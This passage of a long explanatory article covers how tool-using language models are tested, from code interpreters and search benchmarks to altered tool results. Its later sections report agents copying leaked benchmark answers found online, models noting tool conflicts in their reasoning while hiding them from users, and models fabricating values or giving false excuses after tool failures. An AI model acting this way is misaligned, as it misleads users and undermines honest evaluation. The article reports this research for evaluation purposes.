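The model then wrote a program that looked for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs and correctly counted 940. It had found the equation without using Python, but with the program it didn't have to analyse the equation in general.

In another example, the model tried special cases in Python, guessed the answer and then looked for a proof. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the role of code in each solved run, and likewise found that their model used code more for exploration than for plain arithmetic.

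The 9-point figure is less reliable than it looks because it includes whatever the extra training added and relies on one model's ratings. The graders also check only the final answer, so a model can find it by numerical experiment and skip the argument that makes the problem hard for people. A test that required proofs might show a smaller gain.

The gain also varies by subject. Bai and colleagues found large improvements in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but very little improvement in geometry, where the hard part is usually finding the right construction.

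### Which errors an interpreter removes

A simple example shows why the gain is limited. A raffle has tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000, and a ticket wins if its number is divisible by 3 or 5, but not both. How many tickets lose?

A correct program counts the winners:

```python
wins = 0
for n in range(1, 1001):
    if (n % 3 == 0) != (n % 5 == 0):
        wins += 1
print(wins)
```

The code prints 401, so 599 tickets lose. Without Python, the model can count 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5, then subtract the 66 multiples of both from each group, which gives 333 + 200 − 132 = 401. The table shows four ways to get the problem wrong.

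| Error | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error | works in text and writes 391 for 333 + 200 − 132 | 609 |
| Wrong set-up | counts multiples of both numbers as winners | 533 |
| Wrong code | writes `range(1, 1000)`, which leaves out ticket 1,000 | 600 |
| Output misread | gives the number of winners as the answer | 401 |

An interpreter removes only the execution error. In the other three cases the program runs without an error message. For example, Python doesn't detect that a program has allowed "both" when "or" in the question excluded it.

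A tester can classify a failed run by comparing the question with the model's plan, then the plan with the code, then the printed output with the final answer. The first mismatch is usually the error that matters. A model may also ignore a correct output, which needs a separate test.

Real failures can combine these types. Cheng and colleagues show a counting problem in which arrangements that differ only by a rotation or reflection count as one. The standard method is to count the arrangements that each of the 32 symmetries leaves unchanged, then average the 32 counts. Qwen3-30B-Thinking did this in text and got 2420 / 32 = 75.625. The answer must be a whole number, so the set-up was wrong.

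The model then called Python once to check its result, but it typed its own mistaken counts into the program. The program also used integer division, which dropped the fraction and returned 75. Both models could use Python, but only the trained model used it to compute the intermediate counts, where the other model had made its mistake. It then used those counts in the average and got the right answer, 88.

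Bai and colleagues counted how often code failed to run in right and wrong answers. Their trained model attempted each of 60 AIME problems 16 times and got 345 of the 960 attempts right. Every piece of code ran without an error in 36.0% of the wrong answers, and at least one piece failed in 39.4% of the right ones.

By these figures, a run had about a 49% chance of being right if all its code worked, and 26% if some of it failed. Code that runs without errors therefore makes a right answer more likely, but is only weak evidence of one. In about a third of the runs with right answers, even the last piece of code failed, so the model must have relied on an earlier output or its own reasoning.

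Bai and colleagues suggest that when code runs despite faulty logic, it can mislead the model, which then stops checking. This is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it, because many of those 36% may have failed because the model set up the problem wrongly, as it would also have done in text.

### Models trained to use code

PAL relied on examples in the prompt, but since 2025 researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning with a real interpreter.

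In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) started from base models that had not been taught to use a code interpreter. During the first 100 training steps, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80%. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, about 14 points above a version trained the same way without the interpreter. The gap amounts to only about four of the 30 problems, with one attempt at each. When Bai and colleagues tested the same model with 16 attempts per problem, it scored 37.9%.

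The researchers also subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever code failed to run, to discourage bad code. The penalty didn't improve the results, perhaps because the model learned to write code too simple to fail. Their standard training allowed one call per answer. Allowing two raised average accuracy by about 2 points but lengthened the average training step from 237 to 288 seconds. Without any tool, a step took 118 seconds.

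Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained models in the usual two phases, imitation and then reinforcement learning. They made the examples for imitation by replacing the hand calculations in written solutions with code and its output. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Scores for the trained versions are averages over 32 attempts per problem.

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
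|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | not reported |
| Worked examples with code, tested with Python | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Text examples and reinforcement learning, no tool | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Code examples and reinforcement learning, with Python | 67.0 | 49.3 |

This comparison is fairer than Lin and Xu's because the text version also had both stages of training, and it had more reinforcement learning than the Python version (1,080 steps against 400). By the end of reinforcement learning, nearly 98% of the Python model's answers contained code, and its answers were about 40% shorter than before. The gains of 27.0 and 12.6 points measure what a developer can achieve by training with an interpreter rather than without one, not what would happen if a user switched off Python in the finished model.

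Switching off the interpreter can give a misleading baseline. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to imitate solutions that used Python. On BeyondAIME, the trained model scored 53.5% with Python and 34.1% without it. A tester who saw only those two scores would credit the interpreter with 19.4 points. But the original model had scored 54.3% without any tool, so the training had damaged its reasoning in text, and Python made up for most of the loss. Without Python, the trained model still wrote programs, invented their output and often ran out of tokens.

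When the researchers mixed text-only solutions into the examples, the score without Python recovered to 49.0%, while the score with Python hardly changed. Bai and colleagues saw a similar drop when they took the interpreter away from their trained model. When a model has learned to depend on code, testers should therefore also report the score without tools for either the original model or a version trained equally hard in text.

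### Calling the tool too seldom or too often

The no-tool baseline also helps to judge whether a model uses its tool sensibly, which a count of calls alone cannot show. A model calls the tool too rarely if it fails a task without a call and usually succeeds when it makes one. It calls the tool too often if the extra calls use time and tokens but leave the result unchanged or make it worse.

Models that learned to reason at length in text tend to call a code interpreter too rarely or too late. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, found that DeepSeek-R1 used code on only about half of 100 problems, even though the prompt asked for it. When they wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning for it, proposing to solve the problem "using multiple python code calls", the share rose to 90%.

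The model still wasted effort, often doing a long calculation by hand before it wrote any code or checking Python's arithmetic by hand afterwards. So the researchers took 30 problems and inserted hints at the points where this happened, such as a remark that Python could do a tedious step. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these examples used about 30% fewer tokens with similar accuracy.

Models commonly call tools too often early in training. When Cheng and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter model on examples with Python, the number of calls rose quickly while accuracy fell. The model had learned how to write a tool call but not yet when one was useful, so it repeated checks or looped until it reached its length limit. Accuracy recovered with more training. If reinforcement learning began before that recovery, it reinforced the bad habits and training eventually collapsed.

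Calling the interpreter more often doesn't always help, even when it does no harm. To get their model to use Python earlier, Lin and Xu first added a small bonus for early code to the reward, and training became unstable. The cause was the usual adjustment, which expresses each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. Suppose four runs of one problem are all correct and their rewards, with the bonus, are 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. After the adjustment, their scores are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The differences between these scores come entirely from the bonus, so the last run gets a strong penalty for late code even though its answer is correct.

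Lin and Xu solved this by adding the bonus after the adjustment and limiting its size, so it could never outweigh correctness. The model then made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of rounds of code rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. Accuracy on AIME 2025 didn't change noticeably, so a tester who took frequent calls as a sign of skill would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved greatly.

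In other cases, frequent calls are part of a better method. Cheng and colleagues compared two strong models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, as teachers for a small model. Both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with Python. GPT-OSS used Python on 99.7% of problems, writing short snippets that built on earlier results. MiniMax used it on 66.4% and wrote longer, self-contained programs. A small model that learned from GPT-OSS averaged 29.3 calls and 37,200 tokens per problem. One that learned from MiniMax averaged 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens, and was less accurate. Short snippets are probably easier for a small model to get right.

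What a model does between calls seems to matter more than how many calls it makes. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, gave up on attempts that weren't working and reasoned backwards from the goal. Stronger and weaker models alike broke problems into smaller steps. Adding the stronger models' habits to the training examples improved two of three models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 10.7% at the reinforcement learning stage. The third, Qwen3-8B, did worse than with ordinary training.

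## Testing search as a tool

Even a sensible query can return ten passages, and the model must work out which of them, if any, answers the question. It also can't plan all its searches in advance, because the words for the second query often come from the first result. Tests with a calculator or an interpreter barely measure these abilities, so search needs separate tests.

### A question in two steps

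MINT's search tasks come from HotpotQA. A question in that style about the invented museum might be "Where was the architect who designed the Harbour Museum in Tolvik born?"

The model first calls `search("Harbour Museum Tolvik architect")`. The observation reads: "The Harbour Museum opened in 1968 in a building by Ada Lindqvist. The architect Jon Berg added a café wing in 1996." The first sentence is the relevant one because it names the architect of the original building. The model then calls `search("Ada Lindqvist birthplace")`, reads that she came from Sandhavn, and gives that as its answer.

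Suppose the model picks Berg instead, because the word "architect" appears next to his name. It calls `search("Jon Berg architect birthplace")` and gets an accurate passage saying that Berg came from Elvdal. The model reads it correctly and answers "Elvdal". The second result could not have revealed the mistake, because the passage fits the query. A tester can find the mistake by comparing the trace with a list of the passages that a correct run should find.

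In a longer chain of searches, an early mistake can affect more of the later steps. One question from GAIA, a test for general assistants, starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller. The model has to identify the smaller one, find that person's NASA astronaut group, look up how long each member spent in space, leave out those who never flew, and give the name and minutes of the member with the shortest time. The right answer is "White; 5876". If the model misidentifies the astronaut in the picture, it may do all the remaining work on the wrong group.

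### GAIA and BrowseComp

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps. Each answer is a number, a few words or a short list. A program tidies up its format and compares it with the stored answer. In 2023, people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%.

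By October 2025, the best result in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) on the 165 public GAIA questions was 64.8%, from Claude Opus 4 for $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered one fewer question correctly, for $122. These scores are old, and they don't isolate search. Some GAIA questions come with a spreadsheet or a picture, and a model may be able to answer them without opening a web page.

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests search with 1,266 questions, each of which describes its answer through several obscure clues, such as a three-day event that a school held in 2002. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find but easy to check. The designers confirmed that the models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's own research agent, couldn't solve them. A judge model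 compares each final answer with the stored one. BrowseComp is more forgiving than a chain like the museum question in one respect, because a model that has found the wrong school can notice that it doesn't fit the other clues.

Leading models now solve about nine questions in ten. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. A score near 91% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the top three are too close to rank.

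The set-up also affects scores on search tests. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own documents, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of several agents.

### Finding an answer or confirming a guess

A high score on BrowseComp doesn't prove that a model is good at searching, because the model may be able to answer the questions without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how six models scored without tools on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. With four attempts at each question, every model solved at least a fifth of every test.

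On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without search and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4%. With search, they solved 73.0% and 69.8%, gains of 28.5 and 49.4 points. MiniMax gained less partly because it had fewer questions left to solve. But assuming both models still solved every question they had solved without search, DeepSeek solved 62% of the remaining questions and MiniMax only 51%.

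The researchers then took a fixed collection of documents, removed every one that supported the right answer, and let the models search the rest. Their average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. In ordinary runs, more than half of the models' queries contained key information that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a search result. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that models often guess an answer and use search mainly to confirm it.

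The queries support this fairly well, but the fall in scores is harder to interpret. A model loses a point here if it drops a guess because it can find no support for it, yet a user might prefer that to a confident answer from memory. Many of the remaining documents also looked relevant, so they may have misled some models.

*LiveBrowseComp* is designed to stop models from answering from memory. Each of its 335 new questions depends on a fact from the 90 days before its writers built the test. The writers started from records such as newly disclosed software flaws, film releases and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. They dropped any question that at least one of three people solved within 30 minutes. Without tools, all the models scored below 2%. The table gives average scores with search for eight of the 11 models.

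| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 |

All 11 models scored lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, by between 14 and 36 points. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score but beat GLM 5.1 on the new questions. People found the two tests about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so a plausible explanation is that the models could rely less on memory for the new questions. The search service and page reader they used may also have contributed, if these tools handle recent, obscure pages worse than older ones.

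### A poor search engine or a poor searcher

A model can also fail because its search engine is bad. To separate this from the model's own mistakes, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question and its answer, and had it look for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking these pages and looking for missing ones, which left 830 questions. On average, each question has about six documents with evidence and 76 decoys that came up in Google searches for parts of the question.

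The researchers then ran the same models with different search engines. BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns the query and every document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers lie closest to the query's, so it can find a passage that expresses the same idea in different words. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents.

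In the table, "evidence found" is the share of the verified documents that the model's searches returned at any point in a run. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right answers, BM25 | Right answers, Qwen3 engine | Evidence found, BM25 | Evidence found, Qwen3 engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 50.8 |
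| gpt-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 16.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 22.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

Replacing BM25 with the better Qwen3 engine more than doubled gpt-4.1's score. It also reversed the order of two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4 with BM25 but 7.4 points behind with the Qwen3 engine. Still, the model mattered more than the engine in some comparisons. GPT-5 with BM25 beat gpt-4.1 with the Qwen3 engine by 20 points, partly because GPT-5 searched about 23 times per question and gpt-4.1 about nine.

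A tester can measure how well a model reads and combines evidence, without testing its searching, by giving it the right documents. When Chen and colleagues did this, gpt-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. This gap of about 10 points grew to 25 when the models had to find the evidence with the Qwen3 engine. Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, although its prompt included an instruction to use the tool. Supplying the documents makes scores slightly too high, because the model has no decoys to reject.

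The harness caused some of the failures too. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document that contained it. When gpt-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Scoring the evidence separately from the answer can reveal differences between models with similar accuracy. With the Qwen3 engine, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-4.1 got almost the same share of answers right, but Claude found 51% of the evidence and gpt-4.1 only 37%. Claude apparently used what it found less effectively. On a single question, a wrong answer with all the evidence in context suggests that the model misread the evidence or reasoned badly, while a right answer with no evidence suggests memory or luck. The measure misses some successes, though, because a model may find the same fact in a document that nobody labelled as evidence.

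Tests can also score citations. With the Qwen3 engine, 92% of o3's citations were to verified evidence, compared with 83% of GPT-5's, but o3 cited sources in only 78% of its answers, compared with 98% for GPT-5.

### The live web or a frozen collection

With a frozen collection, every model searches the same documents, and another team can repeat the test years later without paying for a commercial search service. A frozen collection also allows experiments that are impossible on the web, such as removing all the evidence. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) keeps the BrowseComp-Plus documents but replaces the search engine with terminal commands, so the model searches the files directly.

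But a small collection can exaggerate differences between search engines. The original collection consists of pages gathered for these very questions, whereas nearly everything on the web is irrelevant to them. Chen and colleagues added general web pages until they had 9.8 million documents, almost a hundred times as many as before. For Qwen3-32B, the Qwen3 engine's lead over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. Chen and colleagues point out that the better engine remained ahead, but they tried this with only two models, both weak searchers.

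Newer collections address this. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus with 553 million documents from a web collection that other researchers built for a different purpose. A question stays in the set only if an automatic check, a separate agent and human reviewers all confirm that the collection supports every step. *CORE* also uses BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which has 232 questions and a November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia.

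Models can still answer from memory when the document collection is frozen. The models tested in *LiveBrowseComp* solved 20% to 44% of BrowseComp-Plus without searching, and that share will probably grow as newer models learn more. Questions about recent events avoid this problem for a while, but they require the live web or a new document collection.

Testing on the live web is closer to what users get, since some pages fail to load and rankings change from week to week. The score then depends on the search service and the date as well as the model. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, compared four models with four search services on BrowseComp. As of August 11, 2026, the highest-scoring combination was Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search, at 89.0%. A frozen collection of pages is better for comparing models, while a live test is better for deciding which product to use.

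### Test answers on the web

A model that searches the live web may find the test itself. Unlike memorisation, this leak happens during the run, so it can affect a model that has never seen the question before.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2025) looked for such leaks in three Perplexity search agents. The researchers checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. This happened on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2% to 4% in GPQA (graduate-level science questions). In one trace, the agent compared its own answer with the leaked one and chose the leaked one.

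The affected questions might have been easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added roughly half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam, a small difference that can still decide which model ranks first.

The true effect may be larger, because the check covered only one website. When the researchers allowed only pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, though some of the excluded pages may have contained legitimate information. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

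In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined every page that an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, retrieved while answering medical questions. They distinguished web addresses that only pointed to a test, pages with the wording of a question, and pages with both the question and its answer. The agent found an explicit answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older exam set that many websites have copied, and for about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA.

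The study estimates that scores on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam were inflated by up to 4%. That is probably too high, because the estimate compares different sets of questions, and the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which could have added at most two percentage points. Seeing a test's name in a web address didn't reliably help the agent.

A high rate of leaks can have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 97% without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it.

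Restricting an agent to reputable sources doesn't fully prevent leaks either. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated medical sources, had no leaks on those 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in the PubMed database.

Leaks have also affected published BrowseComp scores. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in an unintended way. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran these questions, eight answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only five answers were still right on the second run, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

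Anthropic's earlier checks had missed these cases, so a fixed list of blocked websites is not enough. Test designers sometimes add a canary string, unique text that helps developers keep the test out of training data, but Han and colleagues found copies with the string removed. They recommend using several layers of filters, searching every retrieved page for the wording of the questions, and publishing the full traces so that others can look for leaks.

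## Checking that results are used in later steps

A right answer doesn't show that the model used the tool's result. In the museum run, the calculator returned 862458.45 and the model gave that figure as its answer. But a strong model might have worked out the product itself and given the same answer whatever the calculator returned. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have copied a wrong result or rejected a right one.

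A tester can check whether a model uses a tool's result by changing that result before the model reads it. Suppose the test harness replaces the calculator's output of 862458.45 with 892458.45. If the model answers 892,458.45 euros, it relied on the calculator. If it answers 862,458.45, it either did the multiplication itself or noticed the error and checked, and the trace may show which.

The same method can test whether a model carries a fact through to later steps. If the harness changes the number of visitors in the search result from 48,317 to 51,640, a model that uses the result should answer 921,774 euros. The museum is invented, so the model can't know that the figure is wrong and is right to use it. If the model could check the figure, the change would instead test whether it can spot a bad result.

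A tester who alters a tool's result should count only the runs in which the altered value reached the model. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) planned to alter a tool's result in 248 runs on mathematics problems, but in 27 of them the model never called that tool. Counting those 27 as successes would have made the models look better at resisting errors than they were.

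### The four cases

| Tool's result | What the model does | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Right | follows it | nothing to fix, though only an altered result can show that the model needed it |
| Right | ignores it | finding out whether the model misread the result or preferred its own reasoning |
| Wrong | follows it | a check against an estimate or another source, or a tool that reports its own failures |
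| Wrong | ignores it | a look at what the model did instead, since it may have found the right answer, admitted the failure or invented something |

A wrong result from a code interpreter usually comes from how the model set up the problem or wrote the code, rather than from Python. The model still has to judge whether the output is reliable.

A test needs both correct tool results and deliberately wrong ones. A model that accepts every result will do perfectly as long as the tool works, while one that rejects every result will avoid all the planted errors but get no benefit from its tools.

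### Ignoring a right result

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems, written by models that could run Python. A language model read each solution alongside the correct answer and judged whether the written reasoning conflicted with the code's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained such a conflict, and in more than half of the conflicts the model that wrote the solution followed its own reasoning.

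Not using the code's result is sometimes the better choice, because the code may be wrong. But in every combination of four models and four test sets, at least 15% of the errors occurred even though the code had returned the right result. For a model that solves 55% of its problems, 15% of the errors is about 7 problems in every 100.

In one problem, the model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its reasoning gave 18 and its code then returned 17, but it answered 18. The correct answer is 17, at the points where x² = 16 and y = −1.

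Xu and colleagues call these cases "Tool Ignored", but the name may be too narrow. For this count, they told the judge to check only whether the code had returned a correct result, so the total may include cases where a model tried to use the result but miscopied it.

Their remedy relies on the model's confidence in its own code. For each token of the code, the harness takes the highest probability that the model gave to any candidate. It then computes the geometric mean of these n probabilities:

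C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

If C is at least 0.96, the harness inserts an instruction into the model's reasoning to believe the output. Otherwise it inserts a suggestion to improve the code or rethink the approach. Because C is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, it is sensitive to a single doubtful token. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and a tenth has 0.6, C falls below the threshold, to about 0.94.

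This raised the average accuracy of eight models on five test sets by 4.1 to 7.5 points, without further training. The 32-billion-parameter ReTool model gained the most, but about 5 of its 7.5 points came from two small competition sets. The method can't help when a model confidently writes code for the wrong problem, because the harness then prompts it to rely on a wrong result.

The audit covered only open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and their only tool was a code interpreter. It doesn't show how often a leading model ignores a correct result, or how often any model ignores search results.

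### Following a wrong result

Researchers have been running experiments on the opposite mistake for longer. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) asked five models of the time to work out 300 short expressions, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and included a broken calculator's result in the prompt. They made the result wrong by replacing a digit (25 became 21), changing the magnitude (25 became 205) or flipping the sign (25 became −25).

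The models often copied the calculator's wrong answers and made up justifications for them, and accuracy fell as much as 47% below the best result without a calculator. Warning the models that the calculator could be wrong helped the weaker ones most. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject a result, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones. GPT-4 judged at least 91% of results correctly with every prompt, but after a warning the smaller models also rejected many right results. The number of changed characters predicted rejection better than the size of the numerical error. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 spotted flipped signs most easily, and every model missed many more errors when the correct answer was above a million. A test that uses only one kind of error can therefore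 greatly overstate or understate how careful a model usually is.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 14 newer models, which called the tools themselves. For search, the researchers took 418 factual questions and had a language model rewrite the search results to give a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. For code, they used 300 arithmetic expressions and raised or lowered every number in the output by a factor of between 1.01 and 2. In half the problems, they also flipped the sign.

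The paper reports an adoption rate and an override rate. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the final answer contains the wrong value, counting only runs in which the model saw that value. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model usually answers correctly without a tool. The table gives both rates, in percent, for five of the models.

| Model | Search, adoption | Search, override | Code, adoption | Code, override |
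|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1 | 21.3 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.7 | 44.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 42.8 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 67.7 | 59.1 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.0 | 66.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Average of all 14 | 68.0 | 56.4 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

The override rate is better evidence of a fault, because relying on a tool is reasonable when a model can't answer correctly on its own. GPT-5.4 mini got 93% of the arithmetic right without help, yet it abandoned about half of those right answers when Python appeared to return a different result.

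The search results are harder to judge because a model should often prefer what it finds, as its own knowledge may be out of date. But the override rate was 54% even for facts that never change. All 14 models had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results. The altered pages for each question all gave the same wrong answer, though, so a careful person might also have believed them.

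The problem isn't limited to small models. The researchers also tested stronger models on 90 of the search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the wrong answer in 49% to 59% of the runs in which they saw it, and their override rates were 33% to 40%. The samples are too small to rank the four models, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than any of them.

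Errors also carry over from one tool to the next. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact, use a table to convert it to a number and then do a calculation in Python. They got 98.4% right with working tools and 19.8% right with both search and Python altered.

Many models mentioned a problem with a tool's result in their reasoning but not in their answer to the user. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong result from Python, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases, and it often contained the right value too. Across all the models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a wrong result from search or code included a warning. Testers therefore have to read the reasoning as well as the answer to find out whether a model detects errors.

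How a wrong value reaches the model can greatly affect whether the model adopts it. In a comparison of six models, the models adopted a wrong result in 40.2% of runs when it came from a call to Python, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The two conditions differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool. But a test that puts the result in the prompt, as *Tools Fail* did, may badly underestimate how often a model adopts wrong results from its own tools.

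### Asking the model to check

Yang and colleagues tried several instructions on the same six models. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for code and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, and accuracy hardly fell when the tools worked. Telling them to compare results with what they already knew reduced adoption for search further, to 67.6%, but also reduced accuracy with correct search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

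A compulsory check worked much better than an optional one in *When Tools Lie*. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31 mathematics problems with tools, and the researchers altered at most one tool result per run. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. Both models scored 100% when the harness told them to check their first answer and submit again. When they could choose whether to call a checking tool, they scored between 79% and 85%, mainly because they often didn't check.

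Differences in setup explain some of the apparent contradiction between these results. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi altered only one call, so a model that repeated the call got the true result, which happened in 11 of the 55 runs with a compulsory check. In the larger study, Python kept returning wrong numbers, so running the code again couldn't help. The 31 problems were also easy enough to solve without a tool. A report should therefore state whether a planted error disappears on a second call.

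With the compulsory check, each model also challenged a correct result in one of 31 normal runs, though this didn't change any final answers.

### When the tool returns nothing usable

The model should also say so when a tool fails to return a value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,024 questions about invented records, such as the balance of a bank account. The harness made the model call the right tool, and every call returned the same unusable reply.

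A judge model sorted the responses into four groups. If the balance comes back as `#Zx!!`, an honest report says that the service returned an unreadable value. In an unfaithful refusal, the tested model gives a false reason for not answering, such as being unable to access account balances. In a hedged response, it passes on the value with a warning, and in a fabrication, it states a balance with no warning. The researchers count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest.

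The main model was Google's gemini-2.5-flash, instructed to base its answer on what the tool returned. It gave dishonest responses 14.10% of the time on 688 of the 1,024 questions. The rate excludes the other 336 because they asked for something the tool didn't claim to provide, so a refusal that sounded like an excuse could be true. The rate depended almost entirely on the type of failure.

| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
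|---|---|---|
| Redacted | `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | unreadable text | 23.3% |
| Out of date | old information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | a reply without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| Empty | no data | 8.1% |
| Cut off | a reply that stopped before the value | 3.5% |
| Server error | an error status | 0.0% |
| Timeout | an error status | 0.0% |

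In the first six rows, the tool's reply had the status "ok". The model never gave a dishonest response when the tool signalled an error. The overall figure is the average of the eight rows, so it would change with a different mix of failures and doesn't predict how often a deployed model will mislead its users.

"Dishonest" is also a strong word for some of these responses. Answering "The current balance is #Zx!!" counts as fabrication, but few users would believe it. The rate was highest for redacted and corrupted values, where the model had something to copy. Harmless copying may therefore account for part of the rate.

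Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to begin each answer with the line `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The share of dishonest responses fell to 0.87%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. Just telling the model to verify the result left the share at 6.54%. The researchers conclude that a model needs an explicit alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the improvement may also have come from the instruction's list of what counts as a failure, which included null values, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. Most of the listed failures were in the test.

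Every question in the test involved a failure, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. Anyone who adopts the status line should also test it with working tools. The researchers repeated part of the study with a smaller Gemini model and two open OpenAI models, none of which is a leading model now. They found the same pattern, with higher rates of fabrication in the smaller models.

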